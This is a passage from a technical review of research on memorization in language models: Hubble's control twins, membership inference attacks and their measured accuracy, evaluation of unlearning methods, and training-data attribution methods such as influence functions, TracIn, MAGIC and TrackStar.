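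Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that the left-to-right model sees the same arrangement each time, whereas new cuts make the other model learn the excerpt in different ways. This may be only part of the explanation, because two random cuts in 4,096 tokens miss a given 132-token stretch about 94% of the time, so the prompt and its continuation were nearly always next to each other in training. The cuts mostly changed the more distant context, which the test left out for both models. There is also only one 3B model of each kind, so training the pair with several seeds would help, though the researchers did find the same general pattern in a 1B pair.

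### What the inserted texts represent

Hubble has one run for each combination of model size, training length and data. The effect of the number of copies within a run is well measured because each group contains many texts. The effects of model size, dilution and timing appear across many kinds of text, but their magnitudes are less certain because estimating them requires comparing single runs.

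The researchers also chose what to insert. Hubble's texts are short and complete, and in the main runs every copy is identical. Real personal information more often appears in altered copies and inside longer documents. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on records containing invented secrets and found that the form of a text can matter as much as the number of copies. When the training input already contained the secret, models could repeat it from the prompt but failed to recall it without that help, even after extensive repetition. Recall could become reliable when training required the model to predict the secret from its context. For the same number of copies, measured memorization also changed with the timing of a record and the other records around it. These were fine-tuning experiments, so the effects may differ in pretraining.

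### Whether "dilute" is usable advice

Hubble recommends diluting sensitive data by training on more text. Its experiment kept the sensitive texts and their number of copies fixed while the rest of the data grew, but a developer who downloads five times as many web pages also gets more sensitive text. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 private records and a model leaks 2% of them, or 20. If five times as much data contains 5,000 records and the leak rate falls to 0.5%, the model leaks 25. A person whose record appears once in each dataset is safer with the larger one, but more records leak in total. Texts widely copied online would also gain copies as the dataset grows, so their frequency might not fall.

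Developers usually make the model larger when they have more data, and the larger size works against dilution. Bordt and colleagues measured the combined effect of more data and larger models by training each model on about 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows the models' accuracy on inserted questions minus their accuracy on questions held back from training, in percentage points.

| Model size | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
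|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 5.9 | 14.7 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| 350M | 11.0 | 25.2 | 44.5 | 50.8 |
| 774M | 15.6 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| 1.6B | 15.6 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 43.3 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the training data grew about thirteenfold, yet the gain from four copies more than doubled. (The decline at 144 copies is mostly a ceiling effect, since every model answered over 95% of those questions correctly.)

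Hubble's largest dataset is also about a thirtieth the size of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3, so how well dilution works at commercial scale is uncertain. The advice is most useful for a fixed set of records, such as a company's own customer files, when the added text contains no further copies of them. Even then, training on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion takes five times the compute. Deleting duplicate records first takes much less, and Hubble's developers recommend doing both.

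## Testing membership inference and unlearning against an untouched twin

Hubble's standard models were never trained on the inserted texts, so their outputs show how a model responds to passages it hasn't seen. Researchers can use these outputs as a reference for testing membership inference and unlearning, which are hard to check on an ordinary model. Membership inference is used to infer from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen training texts without retraining the model from scratch.

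### How membership inference works

A membership inference method, usually called an attack even when an auditor runs it, gives each text a score. It labels the text a member of the training data if the score passes some threshold. Three common attacks need only the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens:

- The loss attack averages −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability of the correct token. A low loss suggests that the model trained on the text.
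- Min-K% takes the same average over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities.
- Min-K%++ first rescales each token's log-probability to z = (log p − μ) / σ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities. It then averages the lowest K% of the z values.

Suppose a ten-token sentence has eight easy tokens and a two-token surname, and training on it doubles the probability of each surname token and changes nothing else. The average loss falls by 0.14, but the average over the hardest 20% of tokens falls by 0.69. Min-K%++ also adjusts for how many tokens could plausibly have come next. A probability of 1% is high for a surname after "Dear Ms", where thousands of names would fit, but very low for "America" after "the United States of".

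Researchers usually report an attack's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. Suppose three members have average log-likelihoods of −2.1, −2.6 and −3.0 per token, and three non-members have −2.4, −2.8 and −3.3. The first member scores higher than all three non-members, the second higher than two and the third higher than one. That is six of nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

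### Attacks on Pythia

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on Pythia models, with members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. Besides the loss and Min-K% attacks, they used one that subtracts the loss of a reference model, in case the text is easy for any model, and one that divides the loss by the text's compressed size. The fifth compares the text with slightly altered versions of itself. These are AUCs for the deduplicated 12B model:

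| Texts | Loss | Reference model | Min-K% | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.521 | 0.515 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.683 | 0.690 |
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.517 | 0.524 |
| Wikipedia, non-members with little overlap | 0.666 | 0.677 | 0.644 | 0.631 |
| Wikipedia, non-members from after August 2023 | 0.680 | 0.796 | 0.719 | 0.607 |

When members and non-members came from the Pile's own split, no attack reached 0.6 on any deduplicated model, except on GitHub code. The attacks worked slightly better on larger models.

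The last two rows use the same model and the same kind of members as the row above them. Only the non-members differ, so the higher AUCs cannot mean that the model memorized more. Articles from late 2023 discuss new people and events, which makes them harder for a model trained on older text to predict. Several earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7, and at least some of them had split their texts by date. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one such benchmark, WikiMIA, a simple classifier using only the words in each article, without access to any language model, identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. It did far better than the best attack proposed for that benchmark.

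Overlap between texts also makes membership harder to define. On average, about a third of the seven-word runs in the Pile's Wikipedia test articles also occur in its training data, so the model has partly trained on these "non-members". Conversely, a training text with one token changed would leak almost everything in the original, but an attack may not count it as a member. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the loss attack no longer labelled the text a member, even at a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of real non-members.

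### Deduplication and the choice of non-members

Duan and colleagues also found that the attacks did worse on deduplicated Pythia models than on standard ones. The effect is probably small, since *AttenMIA* (2026) reports that deduplication typically changed the AUC by no more than 0.03.

The comparison also has a flaw, which Wang and colleagues explain. EleutherAI deduplicated only the training data, so a rare document with two copies loses one if both fall in the training set but keeps both if they fall in the held-out set. The two sets therefore contain slightly different kinds of text. Removing held-out texts that overlap with the training data does not fix this. On some splits made that way, a classifier given only the words told the two sets apart with an AUC of 0.86. Avoiding the flaw requires deduplicating all the data and then splitting it at random, which must be done before the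 model is trained.

Pythia's data order provides a way around the problem. Wang and colleagues took the deduplicated models at step 97,000, before the second epoch, and used text from earlier steps as members and text from later steps as non-members. Because EleutherAI had shuffled the data, the two groups differ only by chance, and classifiers without access to the model scored between 0.490 and 0.505 at telling them apart. Six attacks on five model sizes from 70M to 2.8B also performed near chance, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513. The standard errors are about 0.013, so a true AUC of 0.53 is hard to rule out. The tests described earlier did detect an effect of training order in Pythia models, but they pooled tens of thousands of sequences and could use the standard twin as a reference.

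The 2.8B results should be left out because that model almost certainly trained on the wrong version of the Pile, which would make the membership labels wrong. Duan and colleagues had also noticed that when they tested each checkpoint on text from the preceding 100 steps, membership inference stayed near chance throughout training only for the 2.8B model, as one would expect if it had not just trained on that text.

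### Hubble's answer key

*Hubble* chose its member texts at random, so an attack cannot identify them by wording or date. The table shows AUCs for passages from little-read books, with never-inserted passages as non-members. Both 8B models were trained on 500 billion tokens. Any score other than 0.5 for the standard twin comes from chance differences between the two groups of passages.

| Copies of each member | Loss, perturbed model | Loss, standard twin | Min-K%++, perturbed model | Min-K%++, standard twin |
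|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.545 | 0.517 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.486 | 0.620 | 0.493 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.495 | 0.813 | 0.499 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.540 | 0.987 | 0.484 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.545 | 0.949 | 0.543 |

At 64 copies, the loss attack separates members from non-members almost perfectly. At one copy it scores 0.539, slightly better than chance, but more than half of that small advantage also appears in the twin because the single-copy passages happened to be a little easier to predict. Without the twin, an evaluator would have had to guess how much of the advantage came from that difference in predictability.

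A single copy was easier to detect for some other texts. With Min-K%++, the AUC at one copy was 0.580 for exam questions and 0.571 for biographies, compared with 0.510 and 0.500 in the standard twin. *Hubble* describes single-copy detection as near-random, which is fair if the goal is to classify an individual text. But training on a text once does seem to leave a faint trace in a model of this size.

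The published Min-K% figures for the book passages equal the loss figures to three decimals at every copy count, in both models. Min-K% ignores most of the tokens, so it should not match the loss this closely, and these figures are probably weak evidence about how it performs. Min-K%++ unexpectedly gets worse between 64 and 256 copies, possibly because of its rescaling. If the rest of the probability is spread evenly over many other tokens, a correct token with probability p gets z = √((1 − p)/p). That is 1 when p is 0.5 but only 0.03 when p is 0.999, so the score can fall as the probabilities the model gives a text's tokens approach 1.

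### Attacks with many reference models

The poor results on Pythia could mean that one exposure leaves almost nothing to find, or just that the attacks are weak. A stronger attack called LiRA (likelihood ratio attack) builds what amounts to a large family of twins:

1. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts.
2. For each text, they fit one normal distribution to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that did not.
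3. They compute how much better the first distribution explains the target model's loss than the second does.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on parts of C4. With 128 reference models and one epoch of training at about 20 tokens per parameter, the attack's AUC was 0.699 for an 85M model, 0.689 for a 302M model and 0.553 for a 1B model. They could not fully explain why the AUC varied irregularly with model size. When models of every size trained on the same amount of data, the larger ones were more vulnerable.

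So the weakness of the earlier attacks was part of the problem, and one epoch of ordinary training does leave a detectable trace. But the trace is modest even for an attacker with far more resources than an auditor would have. Repetition raises the AUC, as it does in Hubble. A 44M model trained twice on half the data had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it.

The attack is also unreliable for single texts. Hayes and colleagues found that many membership predictions changed with the random seed. They also examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked most likely to be in a 140M model's training data. Of these, 713 were in it, but none was extractable in practice. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference can therefore detect an influence on a text's probability that is much too small to make the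 model reproduce the text.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), which is not specific to language models, argues that LiRA is better for ranking texts than for deciding whether each one was in the training data, partly because members are often rare among the candidates. Suppose an attack flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, about 91% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of 100,000 candidates are members, it flags 10 of them along with 999 non-members, so about 1% of its flags are correct.

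The other obstacle is the compute needed to train reference models. A newer method, RMIA, needs far fewer of them, though Hayes and colleagues found it less effective than LiRA in their setting. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still names retraining as the main barrier to routine audits. Wang and colleagues did not have enough compute to run LiRA on Pythia. For the smaller sizes, the extra seeds might make a version possible that takes less compute. Halfway through training, the ten standard runs of one size have each covered a different random part of the Pile, so most texts have been used in some runs but not others. However, ten models are few for this attack, and the duplicates in the standard Pile would make it less clear which texts each run had trained on.

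### The target for unlearning

An unlearned model should ideally behave like one retrained without the target texts and otherwise keep everything it knows. Checking only that it no longer reproduces the targets is too easy a test, since a model that outputs nonsense would pass. Hubble's developers therefore divided the texts into three sets:

| Set | Texts | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearn | Half of those inserted 256 times | Same as the standard twin |
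| Keep | The other half | Same as the perturbed model before unlearning |
| Unseen | Those never inserted | Same as the perturbed model before unlearning |

The Keep texts are similar to the targets, such as other biographies in the same format, so a method must remove one person's details without changing another's.

The developers tested three unlearning methods, each with many settings, on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, using passages from little-read books and the invented biographies. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) and RR (Representation Rerouting) change the model's internal activity on the texts to be forgotten, while SatImp (Saturation-Importance) lowers the probability of those texts, weighting some tokens more than others. According to Allegro Lab's summary, every method moved the model towards the standard twin on the Unlearn set but also damaged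 the other two sets, and none reached the target. SatImp came closest. Giving the methods the Keep texts as examples of what to preserve did not solve the problem, and RMU and RR did worse that way.

The target is probably a little too strict for the biographies. A model retrained on everything except the Unlearn half would still learn the biography template from the Keep half, so it would predict the Unlearn biographies slightly better than the standard twin does. But the strict target doesn't fully explain the three methods' failure, since they also failed to protect the Keep set.

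### How a model can appear to have forgotten

Matching the twin is a good test of unlearning only if the evaluator also tests wordings that were not used in training. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, further trained nine small models, including two from Pythia, on invented facts. For each they also trained a reference model on the same data without the facts to be forgotten. Many unlearned models matched the reference on the training wordings, but tests with new wordings showed that they had retained the facts. Their loss on reworded facts was on average 2.82 lower than on facts they had never learned, or a factor of about 17 in probability.

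Methods that lower the probability of the targets often also overshot, making the trained wordings much less likely than they were under the reference model and damaging other knowledge. If a text is strangely improbable for a model, an observer can infer that someone tried to remove it.

Yang and Yeung retrained the reference model several times and found that the results varied. For one fact in ten, the loss differed by about 0.93 or more between otherwise equivalent retrainings. Hubble has only one standard twin for each 8B configuration, so a small distance from that twin may not be meaningful.

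*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that matching a retrained model's outputs is not enough to show that unlearning worked, because traces of the targets can still be recovered from a model's internal activity. It recommends comparing that activity with the retrained model's too.

### Suppressing memorized text in Pythia

Most models have no untouched twin to serve as a reference. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, tried to stop Pythia models from reciting training text without changing their weights. They compared the full model's probabilities with those of a reference model that had less exposure to the text, and noted the tokens on which the full model had the largest advantage. They used the model's activity at those tokens to calculate one direction that signals likely recitation and another that counteracts it. During generation, the method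 applies a correction only where the signal passes a threshold.

On sequences that the 6.9B model mostly reproduced, the rate of exact reproduction fell from 89.31% to 6.96%. But perplexity on other text rose sharply, from 19.46 to 29.15. This increase of about 50% means that the probability of a typical correct token fell by a third. One competing method, which removes selected weights, left 14.65% of the sequences reproducible but raised perplexity by only 20%.

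The researchers attribute the cost to the fact that pretrained models "lack a clean forget/retain split". In their reference test on the 2.8B model, they used checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 10,000. These checkpoints had less exposure to the text, but they are also much worse language models, so the comparison reflects general knowledge of English as well as memorized passages. A twin trained to the end without those passages would separate the two. It would also show what reproduction rate to aim for, which may not be zero because some sequences may be formulaic.

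One check used controlled pairs, in which one model had trained on inserted strings and the other had not. The difference between the two models of a 2.8B pair predicted which tokens a 6.9B model had learned from the insertions, with an AUC of 0.95. The 6.9B model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing, so confidence alone does not separate memorized tokens from ones that are easy to predict.

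### What an auditor can learn from a model alone

An auditor who has only the finished model, and no twin, can sometimes prove that it trained on a text by getting it to reproduce a long passage that nobody could guess. Failure to reproduce the passage, or an unremarkable membership score, is not evidence that the text was absent, because extraction and membership inference attacks miss most texts that a model trained on only once.

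Anything between those extremes requires a fair set of non-members. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of evaluating these attacks to medical studies. Training many models with and without a text is like a randomized trial. Inserting random texts into one run, as Hubble's developers did, is like a trial in which the patients may affect each other. Testing someone else's finished model is like an observational study, in which members and non-members may differ from the start. The paper proposes statistical corrections for such differences, but they require some members and some non-members of every relevant kind, so they cannot fix a comparison in which every article about 2023 is a non-member.

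Authors and data owners could create their own control group before publication by writing two equally good versions of a sentence, publishing one chosen by coin toss and keeping the other private. If a model later assigns higher probability to the published versions across many such pairs, it very probably trained on them or on copies. Hubble includes a similar test with pairs of paraphrases, and its models began to assign higher probability to the inserted version at as few as four copies.

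Claims of unlearning are harder to verify from outside. An auditor can catch a failure by rephrasing questions about the removed facts and comparing the answers with those for similar facts that the model never learned. In one set of 45 cases tested by Yang and Yeung, this check rejected the model that still knew the facts every time and accepted the retrained reference 44 times. But they also built models that kept the knowledge and only lowered the output scores of the correct answers. In 12 of the 45 cases, these models passed every test based on outputs. Passing such tests therefore does not prove that the information is gone, especially if the developer knows what the auditor will ask. For dangerous knowledge, models pretrained without the material (covered in a later section) could provide the missing reference.

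## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

Twins and random insertion show the effects of texts that researchers picked before training. Often, though, researchers start with a finished model that gives a false answer or a toxic reply, and want to know which of its millions of training documents are responsible. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output or behaviour. Retraining the model with one document left out at a time would take far too much compute, so most methods use gradients instead. The gradient of a text's loss has one number per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.

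### Average effects and effects in one run

Asking what a document did to a model can mean two things. The average effect is how much an output would change, over many new runs with fresh seeds, if the document were missing. The run-specific effect is how this particular model would have differed if the same run, with the same starting weights and data order, had gone ahead without the document. These invented losses on a test question show that the two can disagree:

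| Seed | Loss with the document | Loss without it | Change on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.16 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 2.28 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 2.31 | +0.11 |
| Average | 2.20 | 2.25 | +0.05 |

The document helps on average, but the model trained with seed 2 would have been slightly better without it. An auditor of a released model therefore needs to know the effect in that model's own training run, although the average effect is what a developer needs when choosing data for the next model.

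Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of any attribution method into two parts:

error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs.

A better method can reduce only the first part. Fixing the seed and the data order removes the second part, so run-specific effects are predictable in principle.

In their 2026 position paper, Biderman, Khan and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate the two questions. The difference matters because text seen late in training has more influence. A document that Pythia trained on at step 142,000 could appear at any step if the data were reshuffled, so its average effect across reshuffled runs may be much smaller than its effect on the published model.

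### Influence functions

The classical tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed long before language models. It gives the rate at which some measured quantity φ, such as the loss on a test question, changes as a training example z gets slightly more weight in training:

influence(z, φ) = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w*)

- w* is the trained model's weights, which the formula takes to be the lowest point of the total training loss.
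- ∇ℓ(z, w*) is the gradient of the loss on the example. Giving the example more weight pushes the model in the opposite direction.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the push into a movement of the lowest point, which is large in flat directions and small in steep ones.
- ∇φ(w*) converts that movement into a change in the measured quantity.

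A model with one weight illustrates the formula. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the loss on each is half the squared distance from the weight, and φ is the weight itself. The weight that minimizes the total loss is the mean, 3. The curvature H is 3, because each example contributes 1, and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The influence is therefore −(1/3)(−3) = 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower the weight by 1, to 2. The actual new weight is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The formula is a linear approximation, and it is more accurate when each example is a smaller part of the data. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted change would be off by 0.1%.

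This works well when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), as in linear regression. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, explain why neural networks break the assumptions. A network's loss has no single lowest point and is flat in some directions, so H has no inverse. Researchers usually add a small constant to H to make it invertible, but this changes the answer. A language model has also rarely converged when training ends, and an intermediate checkpoint certainly hasn't. The formula also doesn't account for data order, which measurably affects Pythia.

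The size of H is also a problem. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods such as EK-FAC and TRAK approximate it.

### Gradient similarity along the training run

Another family of methods follows the updates that training actually made. In the simplest training algorithm, one step on example z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on a test text q then falls by η times the dot product of the two gradients. A method called TracIn adds this up over saved checkpoints:

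score(z, q) = sum over checkpoints of η × ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(q).

Here is the calculation for a model with two weights, two training examples and two checkpoints, all invented:

| | Early checkpoint (η = 0.1) | Late checkpoint (η = 0.05) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of test text | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | |
| Gradient of example A | (3, −1) | (2, 1) | |
| Gradient of example B | (−1, 4) | (1, 5) | |
| Dot product with A | 6 − 1 = 5 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 |
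| Dot product with B | −2 + 4 = 2 | 1 − 5 = −4 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |

Example A helps the model predict the test text at both checkpoints. Example B helps at the early checkpoint and hurts at the late one, so it scores zero, the same as an irrelevant text.

The sum also leaves out what happens to a change after the model makes it. A fuller estimate, for the rise in test loss if the model had skipped z at step t, is

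η(t) × ∇ℓ(q, final weights)ᵀ × M × ∇ℓ(z, weights at step t),

where M multiplies together a factor (I − ηH) for every later step. These factors describe forgetting. If η times the curvature is 0.001 in some direction, a change in that direction shrinks to 37% of its size after 1,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after 10,000.

That estimate still assumes the simplest training algorithm, but nearly all language models use AdamW, which rescales the update to each weight by the recent size of its gradients. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this and compared the estimates with real retraining. For GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia text, the correction raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.43 to 0.83 at one learning rate. For a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67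 at the lowest learning rate tested but reached only 0.28 at the highest. Errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of later steps. Both conditions are unfavourable for a text from the first few thousand steps of Pythia's training, when the learning rate was near its peak and about 140,000 steps remained.

### Retraining as the standard of proof

Researchers usually test attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score:

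1. They draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same fraction, such as 1%.
2. They train a model on every subset and record its loss on a test example.
3. They predict each of those losses with the attribution method.
4. They compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

The correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of subsets and d is the difference between each subset's predicted and actual rank. A method that ranks four subsets correctly except for swapping the middle two scores 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Only the ranking counts, so a method can score well while getting the size of every effect wrong.

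Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating through the whole training run, step by step from end to start. Storing every intermediate model would take too much space. *GUILD* (2026), a robotics paper that uses MAGIC, explains that the program instead saves some checkpoints and re-runs the steps between them when it needs a model it didn't save. With a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions. Existing methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier and no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's accuracy dropped as more data was removed.

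This precision takes three to five times the compute of training the model, for each output a researcher wants to explain. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of passes by measuring combinations of outputs together, which they tested on a 92M-parameter language model trained on simple stories. Neither study covers a pretraining run as long as Pythia's. Reruns of Pythia also diverge from the published models, so an exact calculation on new machines would describe the rerun and only approximate the original.

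Public checkpoints and a known data order still help a great deal. A researcher can look up when the model trained on a document and take the gradient from the nearest checkpoint, instead of assuming that the model saw the document at every checkpoint. To remove the effect of a document seen at step 100,000, the researcher can retrain from there without it and save 70% of the compute of a full rerun. EleutherAI used this shortcut when it swapped pronouns late in Pythia's training, an experiment covered in a later section.

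Faster estimates of influence cannot replace retraining experiments, because only retraining shows how wrong an estimate is. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. Even a high datamodeling score is limited evidence about single documents. Each random subset used to compute the score leaves out many examples at once, so the score mostly tests whether a method predicts their combined effect. To show that ten particular documents caused a behaviour, a researcher has to retrain the model without those ten.

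### Influence that changes sign

Lee and colleagues used checkpoints to study when in training a text affects the model, as well as how much. They avoided computing the Hessian by sampling many sets of weights close to a checkpoint and measuring whether the losses on two texts rose and fell together.

The first test used a small network that learns facts about animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" improved its predictions about "sparrow". Later, while it was learning to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" made those predictions worse. Retraining confirmed the pattern, and leaving out an example had the largest effect when its estimated influence peaked.

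In Pythia, the researchers measured how much tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text, such as the second half of a repeated name, influence one another. This influence began to grow around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then fell. Influence between opening and closing brackets started out helpful but soon turned harmful. The researchers did not retrain Pythia to check these estimates. In a separate small model, giving extra weight to repeated patterns helped the model learn to continue them faster, and the speedup was much larger when the extra weight was added as the skill began to form than when it was added earlier.

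So example B in the invented calculation is realistic. A single score for the whole run can be correct as a total without showing at which stage of the run a text mattered.

### Whether influential documents state the fact

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the passages that most influence a model's correct answer, such as that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, also state the fact. The paper uses an 8B-parameter model trained for two epochs on C4 (160 billion tokens in 365 million passages). Its method, TrackStar, computes a gradient for every passage, corrects it for the training algorithm and compresses it to 65,536 numbers. The compressed gradients take up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also reduces the components that all factual questions share and scales each gradient to the same length. Without this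 scaling, long irrelevant passages often ranked highest because their gradients are large.

The researchers compared TrackStar with two search methods that don't use the model: BM25, which ranks passages by shared words, and Gecko, which compares numerical summaries of meaning. Each method retrieved ten passages for each of 5,415 facts. The researchers used a separate language model to check whether each passage stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

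| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Passages that state a fact are thus often not the ones that most affect the model's answer. For facts mentioned 100 to 1,000 times in C4, about 40% of TrackStar's passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names involved. Some passages that don't state the fact can still support a guess. For example, a passage saying that a Dutch poet was born in Amsterdam supports the guess that he spoke Dutch. For an Ethiopian man named Alemayehu Shumye, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, which suggests that the model guessed the city of his death from his name. Other results look like noise, such as the top passage for Cadillac, which advertised a gaming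 podcast. When the model answered incorrectly, only 7% of the passages supported its answer, and many of those were for questions with more than one right answer.

TrackStar's lead on influence is partly a result of the test's design, because the test measures the effect of one extra training step, which a gradient dot product approximately predicts. This is the effect of adding a passage to the finished model's training, not the average or run-specific effect of having trained on it. A passage that taught the model a fact early on may have almost no effect on the finished model, which already knows the fact. The finding that influence and factual support differ is plausible, but retraining without the passages would be a stronger test. Chang and colleagues considered that infeasible at this scale.

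Results also depend on how many words the question shares with its source. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on models including Pythia-1B. For the fact-tracing test, they replaced names in the supporting texts with similar but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that shared words were less of a clue. BM25 then placed 31% of the supporting texts in its top 50, compared with 49% for a plain comparison of gradient directions. BM25 had often performed best in earlier tests without the replacements. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes the same conflict between benchmarks and uses invented facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them.

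### Matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of OLMo models, 4.6 trillion tokens, for exact matches with parts of a model's reply. Its index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest matching stretches, keeps those with the rarest words, and ranks the documents containing them by BM25. Tracing a typical reply of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

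OLMoTrace can show where a phrase occurs in the training data. In one example, an OLMo model solved a competition problem, and the tool showed that one of its calculations appeared word for word in the training data. But the researchers warn against treating a match as a cause. The model might have done the calculation correctly without that document, or learned it from hundreds of others. Even when a passage is too long and arbitrary to arise by chance, a match does not show which copy the model learned from. Matching also misses any influence that doesn't preserve the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code made OLMoTrace miss the source of longer snippets.

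### Finding toxic training text

Attribution might let developers find the data behind a harmful behaviour and remove it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues trained a 160M Pythia model on a billion tokens of web text and ranked the documents by their influence on toxic output. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

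Ranking whole documents was too coarse, because common function words and odd tokens in harmless text contributed to high scores. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens, and penalized the model for learning those clusters, about 2% of the tokens, during pretraining. This cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten in models of up to 1B parameters, with little loss of fluency. Matlin and colleagues point out that all these models used the same text, so it is unclear whether the approach works on new data. It is also unclear whether it beats a toxicity filter that needs little compute, once the compute for the influence calculation is included.

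Jiao and colleagues' results give reason to doubt attribution methods. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. The best gradient method on Pythia-1B found them with an average score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Adding examples in which an assistant safely refuses a harmful request lowered the score to 0.52, because the method did not reliably distinguish these refusals from the unsafe replies. WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier, scored 0.83 without the refusals and 0.82 with them. Attribution should be most useful when no classifier exists because nobody knows what the harmful data looks like, but its mistakes are also hardest to notice in that case.

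### How Pythia models come to memorize a sequence

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Florian Eichin and colleagues apply gradient attribution to memorization itself. They split the change in a sequence's loss at one training step into a contribution from each training sequence in the batch, one from momentum (the part of an update carried over from earlier batches) and one from weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly. Each contribution is a product of three factors:

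change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment).

Sensitivity is how strongly the sequence's loss responds as the weights move, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new. This averaging makes the sum exact, whereas TracIn's is approximate. Update size is how far that part of the update moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that lowers the loss, and ranges from −1 to 1.

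If a sequence has a sensitivity of 2, training on it with an update of size 0.01 and an alignment of 0.3 lowers its loss by 0.006. If the rest of the batch produces an update of size 0.1 with an alignment of only −0.03, the sequence's loss rises by 0.006, which cancels the reduction.

Eichin and colleagues studied deduplicated Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B parameters, using 32 sequences in each of four classes. Extractable sequences were classed as recited if they had more than five copies and recollected if they had five or fewer. The other two classes were non-extractable controls with matching numbers of copies. Code and repeating patterns were excluded. At each checkpoint, the researchers simulated one update on a batch of late training data with the chosen sequences added. The contributions therefore describe the effect a sequence would have had at that point in training, not the effect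 of its real occurrences.

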